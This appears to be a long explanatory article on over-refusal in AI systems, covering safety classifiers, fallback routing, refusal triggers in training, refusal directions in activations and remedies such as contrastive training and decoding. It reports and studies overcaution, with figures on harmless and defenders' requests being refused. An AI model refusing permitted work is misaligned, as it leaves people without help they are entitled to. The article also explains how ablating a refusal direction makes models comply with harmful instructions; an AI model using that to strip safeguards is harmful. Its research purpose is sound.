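# Why newly released AI models refuse harmless requests, and how developers trace and correct it

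## Where a refusal can arise between the user's request and the answer

Over-refusal occurs when an AI system refuses a request that its developer's own policy would allow. These systems run on large language models, programs that write text or computer code in reply to a request. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the models, and people use them through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Developers want their systems to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or a biological weapon. The same protections also stop harmless requests, and after a new model is released, users often find that these refusals cluster in one subject, language, set of tools or kind of wording.

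A deployed AI system is a chain of separate programs with the trained model somewhere in the middle, and several of them can stop a request on their own. Users usually complain that the model refused, even though sometimes another program blocked the request before it reached the model.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a student asks a chat application how botulinum toxin keeps a muscle from contracting, which is textbook pharmacology. Before the question, the application inserts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the application's maker on matters such as tone and permitted subjects. It may also add descriptions of the tools the model can use, notes from earlier conversations (the "memory") and the text of any files the student has attached. The application may therefore send the model thousands of words along with the dozen the student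 typed.

Next, the package goes to a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads a model's input or output and blocks what it scores as dangerous. On Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's 2026 models, the classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Text that the student never typed can therefore cause the block. For example, according to *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for software developers, Anthropic blocks prompts that ask a model to copy out its internal reasoning, and that instruction may be in a system prompt or a tool description, where the person asking the question is unlikely to look.

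If the package passes, the model writes a response. The model itself may decline at this point because its training has linked requests like this to refusal, and the student then reads a polite refusal of a sentence or two. The software around the model usually handles that refusal like any other text.

A classifier also scores what the model writes, sometimes while the model is still writing, so an answer can break off in the middle. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports 305 refusals on MedXpertQA Text, a set of medical questions. Of these, 266 contained no text, which suggests that the model was stopped before it began writing, while the other 39 already contained substantial clinical reasoning.

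What the student sees depends on the company and the product. When a classifier causes a refusal on Anthropic's API, the developer receives a normal, successful reply with a marker for the reason. With Google's Gemini models, the request fails with an error and Google withholds the blocked content, according to Google's *Safety settings*. OpenAI's API can also return an error, for some customers in the middle of an answer, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may wait through an extra check and then see "This content can't be shown", according to an OpenAI help article on GPT-5.6. Anyone who counts refusals has to know these conventions. Anthropic, for example, warns developers that monitoring based on error rates misses its classifier refusals.

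The form of a refusal does not always show which layer produced it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms: a stop by the classifier, an error when the input fails a validation check, and a refusal the model writes as ordinary text. But Anthropic uses the same marker for the classifier's stops and the model's own refusals in a billing guide for Fable 5.

### When another model answers

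Instead of stopping a request, the system can also pass it to a less capable model, which answers in place of the first; this is called fallback. Anthropic's own applications do this by default and notify the user. A blocked biology request to Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 5, and a blocked request about offensive hacking goes to the older Opus 4.8. The application then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. On the API, if a customer has set up fallback, then for about an hour Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered. One early flag can therefore send many later questions to the weaker model, even if they are harmless.

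API customers have to set up fallback to another model themselves, which probably explains a result in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. Its researchers had read that Opus 4.8 would take over the blocked questions, but in all 1,945 refusals they logged, the reply still named Fable 5 and no second model had answered. A user of the chat application might have received answers to many of the same questions.

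A developer may also start rerouting requests before all its tools tell users about it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent traffic that its monitors rated as high-risk to an older model, GPT-5.2. When OpenAI wrote *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of the command-line tool told users about the switch. In a forum post from that month, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user reported that the tool had become slow, its answers felt different, and GPT-5.2 appeared in the log. This is one person's account, and a log line can't show why the switch happened, but it fits what OpenAI described.

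A refusal can depend on an account's earlier requests. If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on everything it sends to two of the GPT-5.6 models. Two people who ask the same question on the same day can therefore get different results.

### How much each layer contributes

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models and used the technical data returned with each reply to work out which layer had stopped each refused prompt. The makers of the test sets had labelled 5,914 of the prompts benign, and the rest were controversial or harmful. On Opus 5, about half of the refusals came from the provider's classifier, which stopped 794 prompts, 517 of them benign. The model declined another 790 in its own words.

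Other models had a very different mix. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks by the provider and 1,029 written refusals, while two Gemini models together had 57 blocks and 2,272 written refusals. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, had no input blocks and 1,990 written refusals. These counts come from one reply per prompt in August 2026, and the mix will shift whenever a provider adjusts its classifiers. Still, they show that a single refusal rate can be very misleading. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test set of prompts that look harmful but are not, Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the time. The classifier was responsible for 17.4 of those 23.6 points, so the rate mostly reflects the classifier rather than the model's caution.

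### The terms

Four terms recur from here on, and the student's question can illustrate them all.

- A refusal is any outcome in which the requested model does not do the task. Example: the student asks Fable 5, and Opus 5 answers.
- An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the developer's own policy would allow. Example: the model replies that it cannot discuss toxins.
- A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags as dangerous. Example: a classifier blocks the question because an attached lecture handout lists several poisons.
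- A pocket of refusals is a narrow group of requests or users whose refusal rate is far above the average. Example: one pharmacology class meets a block in nearly every session, while the rest of the university notices nothing.

The definition of refusal is broad enough to include a fallback, even if the second model's answer is good, because the user asked for one model and got another. Some researchers use a slightly narrower definition based on the same principle. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle biological risk, records the model's refusals and the provider's blocks separately, then adds them up as total refusal. Over-refusals and false positives overlap but are not the same, since a model can decline a harmless request that no classifier has flagged.

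A model's refusals can be heavily concentrated in one kind of task. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to predict how a piece of software, a game or a database would respond to a given command. Fable 5.1 refused 71% of the tasks about code (374 of 526) and 3% of those about games (11 of 334). The stated reason for almost every refusal was cyber harm, but that is only a policy area, so Saban and colleagues could not tell which content in a task had caused the block.

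In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, an audit of hidden marks in AI-written text, Desyatirikov (2026) asked models to copy a forty-digit number and then pick one of four fruits. Fable 5.1 refused 44% of these requests, while two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, refused none. In the first round, the number of refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending only on the number's last digit, though changing that digit does not seem to make the request any more dangerous.

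### How an average hides a pocket

Developers usually watch the overall refusal rate, and a pocket barely moves it. Take an invented service where every user has the same number of sessions. For 3% of the users the system refuses something in every session. For the other 97% it does so in 1% of sessions. The overall rate is

0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0397,

or about 4%. A service that refused something in 4% of everybody's sessions would show practically the same figure, although there nobody would have lost the use of the product. In the first service about three quarters of the affected sessions (0.03 out of 0.0397) belong to 3% of the users.

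If the pocket shrinks to 0.3% of users, the overall rate becomes 0.003 + 0.997 × 0.01, or 1.3%, compared with 1% if there were no pocket. On a service with ten million users, the new model would fail in every session for 30,000 people, yet an engineer could easily mistake the 0.3-point rise for noise. The pocket shows up only if somebody breaks the figures down by the right category, whether subject, language, tool or account, and nobody may know which one that is until the complaints arrive.

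### Why release is the risky moment

On release day, a developer can simultaneously change nearly every component that handles a request. The model has new weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model. The application may also have a rewritten system prompt, new or recalibrated classifiers, and new software for serving requests.

Anthropic changed the classifiers along with the model when it moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that biology questions did not fall back to another model on Opus 5. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 more capable in biology and gave it classifiers similar to those of Fable 5, so dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) in fields such as virology and toxicology now go to Opus 5. It also added a classifier for some work on building advanced language models.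 A toxicologist who started getting refusals after upgrading could suspect either the new model or the new classifiers, but could not test them separately from a chat window. GPT-5.3-Codex poses the same difficulty, since OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests and also set monitors over it.

A cluster of refusals after a release is therefore not enough to identify the layer that produced it, even when the model's name is known. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier for the Fable models first in its own products and API, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so for a while the same model name referred to two different systems. OpenAI also applies different cyber safeguards in its API and in Codex.

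### Three kinds of cause

Behind any of these layers the cause can be a learned error, a deliberate setting or a software fault.

A learned error occurs when training has linked refusal to something that does not signal harm. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Classifiers also learn from examples, so they make the same kind of error.

A deliberate setting is one that somebody chose knowing it would block some harmless requests. Anthropic calls its blocks on the Fable models "intentionally broad" and advises against using those models for professional biology research, so a refusal there may be intended. Developers often include a safety margin, blocking requests that are probably harmless so as to miss fewer harmful ones. Google lets the maker of each application choose whether to turn on the adjustable filters of recent Gemini models, which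 are off by default, so two applications on the same model can refuse different things. Customers cannot change other filters, such as the one that Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes for prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material.

A refusal can arise from a software fault, which nobody chose and no training produced. For example, if an update made the server attach an old, flagged message to every new request, the model and the classifier would both be working correctly, but on the wrong text. Some documented behaviour is similar. If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal without attempting the fallback, so users can get more refusals at busy times even though the model and the classifiers haven't changed.

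A single refusal can result from both a learned error and a setting. Suppose a classifier gives the student's question a danger score of 0.6, and the developer blocks everything above 0.5. The classifier has learned to score the question too high, but the question would still have passed if the threshold were 0.7. The developer has to decide whether to retrain the classifier or raise the threshold. Raising it to 0.7 would also let through any harmful request that scores 0.6.

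## Refusals that the model learns in training, and how retraining reduces them

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Its developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of requests paired with good responses. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful requests paired with polite declines. This takes few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a training mix with about 5% of such pairs was often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

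Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors endorse a product as if they were real customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but the model learns to associate refusal with the whole request, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". These phrases can become refusal triggers, which are features of wording that the model has learned to associate with refusal, whether or not they signal harm.

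Developers try to prevent this by mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers. In the setup that Xue and colleagues use, training minimises

α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers).

The loss is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. The harmless examples in the mix usually come from a general collection of everyday instructions, such as the public Alpaca dataset. These instructions rarely resemble the harmful requests, so they do little to teach the model that "create a video" is harmless in itself.

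### Finding the triggers

Xue and colleagues extract triggers by removing the harm from each harmful training request and keeping the rest. They ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list the harmless events in the request and then rewrite it with only those events. For example, a request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents becomes a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. To check the result, they send the rewritten request to GPT-4o and repeat the extraction if the model doesn't answer helpfully.

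The test used a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B from which most refusals had already been removed. It refused 3.6% of the extracted triggers before safety fine-tuning and 71.4% after fine-tuning with α at 0.2. When GPT-4o paraphrased the triggers in three steps, each further from the original, the refusal rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4%.

With α at 1, the model refused every trigger and 96.4% of the loosest paraphrases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the helpful answers carry no weight at that setting, and a model trained only to refuse will refuse nearly anything. The runs with α at 0.2 are more convincing evidence that closeness to the harmful training text affects refusal, and that refusal also spreads well beyond that text, since the model initially refused only 2% of the loosest paraphrases.

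### A worked example

An invented model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose it adds up a weight for each word in a request, plus a constant called the bias, and turns the total s into a probability of refusal with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s). Safety training has given "kill" a weight of +2. "Python" has −0.5, the bias is −1, and all other words have 0. For "how do I kill a Python process" the total is

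2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5,

which gives a refusal probability of 62%. For "how do I kill my neighbour" the total is 1, and the probability is 73%.

A crude repair is to set the weight of "kill" to 0. The refusal probability then drops to 18% for the Python question, but it also drops to 27% for the neighbour question, so the model would usually answer a request it should refuse. A better repair is to train on contrasting examples, in which people ask how to kill a process and get an answer, or ask how to kill a person and get a refusal. If this teaches the model a weight of −2 for "process", the Python question scores 2 − 0.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5 and its refusal probability falls to 18%, while the neighbour question stays at 73%. However, "What process would kill my neighbour" now scores −1, which gives it a refusal probability of only 27%.

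Real networks have no such list of word weights, but the same spillover occurs in them. Lu and colleagues, who use the Python question as their own illustration, describe it through gradients. The gradient of a training example is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly make the desired response more probable. Training on a prompt x changes the response to another prompt x′ roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are:

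change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K is the measure of similarity. Using 25 prompts of each kind, they found that toxic prompts and harmless prompts with toxic-looking words had a high K from the start of safety training to the end. A training step that makes the model refuse one kind therefore also pushes it towards refusing the other.

Models tuned on a standard recipe of 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts with safe refusals refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts that looked toxic. Even for a question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. The model might still have answered, but a small change in the wording could have made it refuse.

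### What happens inside the network

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can treat each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and check whether the requests the model refuses produce points in a particular part of that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave a strikingly simple answer. They averaged the activations for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

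r = (average for harmful) − (average for harmless).

They then removed the part of every activation x that points along r, replacing x with x − (x·r)r, where r has length 1. After this change, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions complied with many of them. Adding r to the activations instead made the models refuse harmless instructions.

In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and a separate one for refusal, according to the survey of research in *Minionese* (2026). If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model can refuse a request that its activations do not represent as harmful.

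In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were only 0.4 to 0.6.

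But when they pushed the models along these directions, the choice of direction had little effect on how often the models refused. On Google's Gemma 2, each of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful prompts to between 92% and 100% and refusals of harmless prompts to between 93% and 100%. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because at that strength the model refuses almost everything, but refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at weaker settings. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or said that it was not human.

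Removing directions gave less uniform results. On Gemma 2, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal led the model to answer at most 14.1% of the harmful prompts it had refused, while removing a direction computed from a mix of all 11 kinds led it to answer 81.1%. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a few features common to all 11 kinds of refusal and many specific to one or a few kinds.

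This makes it hard to remove over-refusal without also weakening refusals of harmful requests. In Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat, removing the direction for wrongly refused harmless requests also made the model comply with 73.5% of the harmful requests it had been refusing.

### Where harmless and harmful requests become confused

Directions can be used to switch refusal on or off, but they do not explain why a model refuses a particular harmless request. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, looked in models' activations for signs that they confuse harmless requests with malicious ones. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary ones using only a model's activations, and the probes did this well on three models. When they gave the probes 100 harmless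 prompts of a kind that models tend to refuse, the probes labelled most of them malicious.

They also translated the activations at each layer of Llama 3 8B into the closest words. Ordinary prompts produced words such as "sure" and "glad", and malicious ones produced "sorry". The over-refused prompts produced both "sure" and "unfortunately".

The probe result needs some caution because the ordinary prompts came from Alpaca, where alarming words are rare. A probe could score well just by detecting those words. It would then mislabel "kill a process" as harmful, even if the model's activations also contained the information that the request is harmless.

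Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found signs that a model's internal representations distinguish the harmless prompts it refuses from harmful ones. In Llama 2 7B, the two kinds of prompt formed visibly separate groups at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more and more in deeper layers. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can make groups appear to overlap when they are separate in the much larger original space. A retraining experiment fits the same account, though. After retraining of only layers 12 to 22, the model answered 77% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, as many as after retraining of the whole network. Retraining only the last ten layers gave 56%.

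Chen and colleagues also studied how the confusion grows during training. Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from harmful examples are much alike and add up along a few directions. Take a harmless prompt x that looks risky, and define its refusal margin as

m = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x).

On such prompts, the accumulated gradient from the harmful examples is closer to the gradient for refusing than to the one for answering. A step along it therefore raises m and makes the model more likely to refuse x. This can happen even if the training data contain x with a correct, helpful answer, because the gradients from the harmful examples point in similar directions, while those from the harmless examples are scattered.

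### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

Most of these experiments use prompts that researchers wrote or generated. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work. Campbell and most of the team work at Scale AI, which evaluates models and supplies training data.

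The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so the rates do not describe current systems. A program searched each response for typical phrases and counted it as a refusal if it declined flatly, declined with an explanation or a deflection, or gave generic advice that avoided usable detail. By that count, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell (2026), *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary on the company's website, labels the 12.2% "outright refusal" and treats generic advice as additional, but the paper's figure already includes it.

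The models refused some kinds of request more often than the average suggests. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing the weak points of a machine) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused no requests about log analysis, in which the defender reads records of what a system has done.

Requests with attack vocabulary such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Requests with a statement of permission, such as "I'm on the blue team", were also refused more often than those without one (21.8% compared with 11.6%). When a request had both attack vocabulary and a statement of permission, the refusal rate was 50%.

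This doesn't prove that the words cause the refusals. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups of requests "semantically equivalent", but according to their method section, they sorted existing requests by keyword rather than rewriting each one without the alarming word. A student who types "payload" is probably also asking for something different from a student who doesn't. The test of permission statements is closer to an experiment because the researchers rewrote requests to remove the statement. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they describe the rewritten requests as ones that the models had refused, and models often respond differently to the same text on a second try, so some of the fall could be chance.

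Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A predictor that used attack words and permission statements scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, scored 0.827. They conclude that the models respond to how similar a request's meaning is to harmful content and do not simply match keywords.

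I would not read quite so much into the low keyword score.

The refusal rates imply that only about 5% of the requests, or roughly 120, contained an attack word, and that these requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Attack words are therefore too rare to predict most refusals, even if they have a strong effect when they occur. Embeddings capture topic and style as well as closeness to harm, so their high score shows that something in the request predicts refusal, but not what it is.

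Campbell and colleagues did not examine training, and they leave open what the learned boundary represents. To show that a model learned a trigger, researchers have to change the training data and compare the resulting models, as Xue and colleagues did. Campbell and colleagues do show that legitimate users met refusals in real work, and that the refusals clustered in the tasks that most resemble attacks.

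### Contrastive training

Lu and colleagues add a training stage before safety fine-tuning, so that the model already separates harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar when it learns to refuse.

1. They collect 250 harmless prompts with toxic-looking words and 500 toxic prompts.
2. They train the model to produce similar activations for prompts from the same group and different activations for prompts from different groups. The training applies at a middle layer, and all later layers stay frozen. Pairs that the model confuses most get the strongest correction.
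3. They run the usual safety fine-tuning on the result.

On Qwen2.5 7B, the extra stage raised the share of OR-Bench prompts that the model answered from 34% with ordinary safety tuning to 71%. Adding the harmless lookalikes to the ordinary tuning data instead gave 53%. With the extra stage, the share of safe responses to toxic prompts fell from 95% to 94%. The stage also reduced some general ability. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 45% to 39%.

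Chen and colleagues got weaker results from the method when they used it to retrain models on their own data. Gemma 7B scored 0.89 on a safety test after training with the method, compared with 0.96 after plain fine-tuning. They were promoting a rival method, but the gap suggests that the loss of safety, which was small in the original experiments, may be larger in other models.

The GOAL method combines contrastive training with a correction to the gradients. It computes the gradients of harmful examples and finds the ten directions that account for most of them. Whenever the model trains on a harmless example that resembles a harmful one, GOAL subtracts the part of that example's gradient along those ten directions. It leaves the gradients of the harmful examples unchanged, since weakening them could weaken justified refusals.

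On Llama 2 7B, GOAL raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered from 26% to 77%, while the score on one of two safety tests fell from 0.998 to 0.986. Plain fine-tuning on the same kinds of examples, including 100 lookalikes with helpful answers, reached 66%. Most of the gain on this model therefore came from adding the right examples, which takes the least work of any remedy. But plain fine-tuning isn't reliable, because on Gemma 7B it lowered the share from 62% to 58%.

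### Trigger-aware fine-tuning

Xue and colleagues keep the training procedure but change the harmless half of the data. They replace Alpaca with triggers extracted from the harmful requests, paired with helpful answers. The model then sees the filing cabinet both in a request about theft that is refused and in a legitimate request that is answered.

They needed only 248 such examples, compared with about 22,000 from Alpaca. The difference in refusals was largest in technical subjects. Llama 3 fine-tuned with Alpaca refused 95.8% of a set of school mathematics problems and 99.1% of a set of database questions, while the version fine-tuned with the trigger examples refused 1.0% and 5.4%. Xue and colleagues think the use of words like "drop" and "inject" in database commands is easy to separate from their harmful uses.

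A model that refuses nearly all school mathematics is an unusually bad baseline. Lu and colleagues also mixed Alpaca with refusals and got a less extreme result. Xue and colleagues write that their method makes a model refuse less than it did before safety training, but their main results don't show this on any of the five sets of harmless prompts. They also began with models that had most of their refusals removed, so the experiment resembles a developer's first round of safety training more than the repair of a released model.

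The trade-off depends on how close the examples are to the harmful data. When Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers with looser paraphrases, refusals of ordinary questions rose from 21% to 55%, while the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 8.0% to 3.5%.

### Intervention on representations

A representation is the pattern of activations that a text produces. Zhang and colleagues intervene on it during safety training, in four steps.

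1. They average the representations of 1,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.
2. They compare each malicious training example with that average and give it less weight the more similar it is.
3. They train the model to move its representations of harmful exchanges away from the original ones, using those weights.
4. They train it to preserve its existing refusals, but they insert the beginning of a harmful answer before each refusal, so that the model learns to refuse with more context than the request alone.

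The results varied widely by model. On Llama 3 8B, the average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts fell from 40% to 25%, although on one of them, PHTest, it rose from 11% to 12%. Almost nothing changed on Qwen2.5 7B. On Mistral 7B, which began with weak safety training, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 14% to 21% as the success rate of attacks fell from 46% to 12%. The method made Mistral safer with a smaller increase in over-refusal than most alternatives, but it didn't reduce the over-refusal that was already there.

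Developers can also reduce refusals without retraining by subtracting a refusal direction from the model's activations as it runs. This takes little compute, but it has the problem that Joad and colleagues found. On models that process speech, *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that such steering reduces over-refusal to some extent and may also reduce justified refusals. Steering can also make answers worse. When Lu and colleagues tested a steering method on Qwen2.5 7B, a judging model preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's only 36% of the time.

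Newer methods use more than one direction. *EmoRSS* (2026), which addresses harmless requests that models refuse because of their emotional wording, uses a 32-dimensional space at selected layers.

### Adaptive contrastive decoding

The last remedy changes how the model picks its words. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked at the candidates when Qwen3 8B refused a question about killing in a video game. The first token was "I", as in "I can't", with a probability of 60.8%. Helpful openings were also among the candidates but were much less likely, with "Kill" at 0.87% and "Sure" at 0.41%.

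Their method runs the model twice for each of the first few tokens, once normally and once with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" The difference between the two sets of probabilities shows which tokens belong to refusing. The method then has to decide whether to strengthen those tokens or suppress them, and it strengthens them only if two conditions hold:

- The top token under the refusing prompt is also the top token in the normal run. Formally, 1 divided by its rank in the normal run must be at least 0.9, which only first place satisfies.
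- The normal run's highest probability is at least 0.9 times the highest probability under the refusing prompt.

Suppose the refusing prompt raises "I" to 99% for the video game question. The first condition holds because "I" leads both lists, but the second fails because 60.8% is less than 0.9 × 99%, or 89.1%. The method therefore suppresses the refusal tokens. In the actual experiment, "Kill" rose to 90% and "Sure" to 10%. For an openly malicious request, the normal run would typically give refusal almost as high a probability as the prompted run does, so the method would reinforce the refusal.

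Qi and colleagues report that, on average across Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, refusals of harmless queries fell by 10.35 percentage points, from 29.5% to 19.2%, and refusals of malicious queries rose by 0.13 points. But the averages in their results table show a rise of 0.07 points for malicious queries, and on Llama 3 those refusals fell slightly. Generating each token took about 3% longer.

The models already refused more than 99% of the malicious queries without the method, so this test could hardly show an improvement, and it may miss a real drawback. If an attacker disguises a harmful request well enough that the model is only 60% inclined to refuse, the method would suppress the refusal just as it did for the video game.

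### What the remedies cost, and who uses them

All four remedies have results for some version of Llama 3 8B on OR-Bench, which allows a rough comparison.

| Remedy | Compared with | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful requests that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training (Lu and colleagues) | Ordinary safety tuning | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Trigger-aware fine-tuning (Xue and colleagues) | Safety tuning with Alpaca | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
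| Intervention on representations (Zhang and colleagues) | Released model | 65.2% → 39.0% | 13.7% → 8.6% |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding (Qi and colleagues) | Released model | 67.2% → 30.9% | 0.7% → 0.9% |

Results in the last column are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the studies used different prompts and scoring methods. Zhang and colleagues attacked their models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, while Qi and colleagues used mostly plain requests. Xue and colleagues scored responses by searching for words like "sorry", while the others used a model to judge whether responses were harmful.

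Trigger-aware fine-tuning has the clearest drawback in this table, with nearly six times as many harmful requests getting through as with Alpaca. That may be a good tradeoff for a developer worried about rude jokes, but probably not for one worried about biological weapons.

No developer is publicly known to use any of these four methods in a commercial model. Lu and colleagues worked at Huawei but report tests only on open models from Alibaba and Meta, and the other three methods come from universities. The largest model in any of these retraining and decoding experiments has 13 billion parameters, and Qi and colleagues write that they don't know how their method would perform at 70 billion or more. Customers who use a model through an API can't apply the methods, because all of them require access to the model's weights, activations or full token probabilities. *AOR-Bench* tested a remedy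 that needs no such access, a prompt instructing the model to consider the whole situation and the speaker's likely intent before deciding whether to refuse. The prompt reduced over-refusal in commercial models including GPT-Audio and Gemini 3, but prompts like this can't affect refusals by a separate classifier.

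## How safety classifiers come to block harmless requests

A safety classifier only has to sort texts into dangerous and acceptable, so developers can usually build one from a smaller and cheaper model than the one it guards. Much of the public information about how developers build these classifiers comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and shows several points at which harmless requests start to look dangerous.

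### From written rules to a score

The developers first write a constitution, a list in plain language of what the classifier should block and what it should let through. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless list is much longer and includes common medications, school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier should react only to chemical weapons. Some harmless entries reuse words from the harmful list, such as the purification of natural gas or a "release system" for a computer program, presumably to keep the classifier from reacting to the words alone.

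The developers then turn the rules into a classifier in four steps.

1. A language model with no training in refusal writes requests for the categories on both lists, and then writes harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model filters out any refusals, and software multiplies the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and varying the system prompt.
3. The developers add a pool of harmless texts, which Anthropic collected from contractors and not from its users.
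4. They train a language model on all these examples to give any new text a score for how likely it is to be harmful.

The classifier therefore learns what "harmless" means mostly from texts another model wrote. If nobody thought to put a subject on the harmless list, the training data may contain few examples of it, and the classifier has to judge requests about that subject by their similarity to other examples.

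Examples from the harmless list also help the classifier catch attacks. When Sharma and colleagues included them, detection improved by over 40%, probably because the classifier then gave harmless requests lower scores, so the developers could block at a lower score without stopping more ordinary users. Classifiers built from a model that already had ordinary safety training did worse than those built from a model without it. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the effects of the earlier training carry over, such as a tendency to treat all talk of explosives as harmful.

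A classifier flags some harmless requests because its instructions require it to. Sharma and colleagues wrapped each conversation in instructions that told the classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. A novelist explaining an invented language to the model could therefore be flagged.

Scoring an answer while the model is still writing it is harder, because the training labels apply to whole answers. Take two training answers that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, even though nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, address this in a probe that reads the guarded model's activations. During training they give each position t in the text the weight

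w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where z is the score before its conversion to a probability, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. Positions that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can rate the opening paragraph harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a strong correction.

They also average the score z over 16 tokens, because otherwise a single false alarm would be enough to cut off an answer. If one token scores 8 and its fifteen neighbours score −4, the average is −3.25. Averaging therefore lowers the estimated probability of harm at that token from over 99.9% to about 4%.

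### Where the threshold goes

The system blocks every text that scores above the developer's threshold. Two formulas describe the result:

false-positive rate = harmless requests flagged / all harmless requests

precision = harmful requests flagged / all requests flagged

Imagine a service that receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives 95 hits and about 10,000 false alarms, so the precision is

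95 / (95 + 10,000) = 0.94%.

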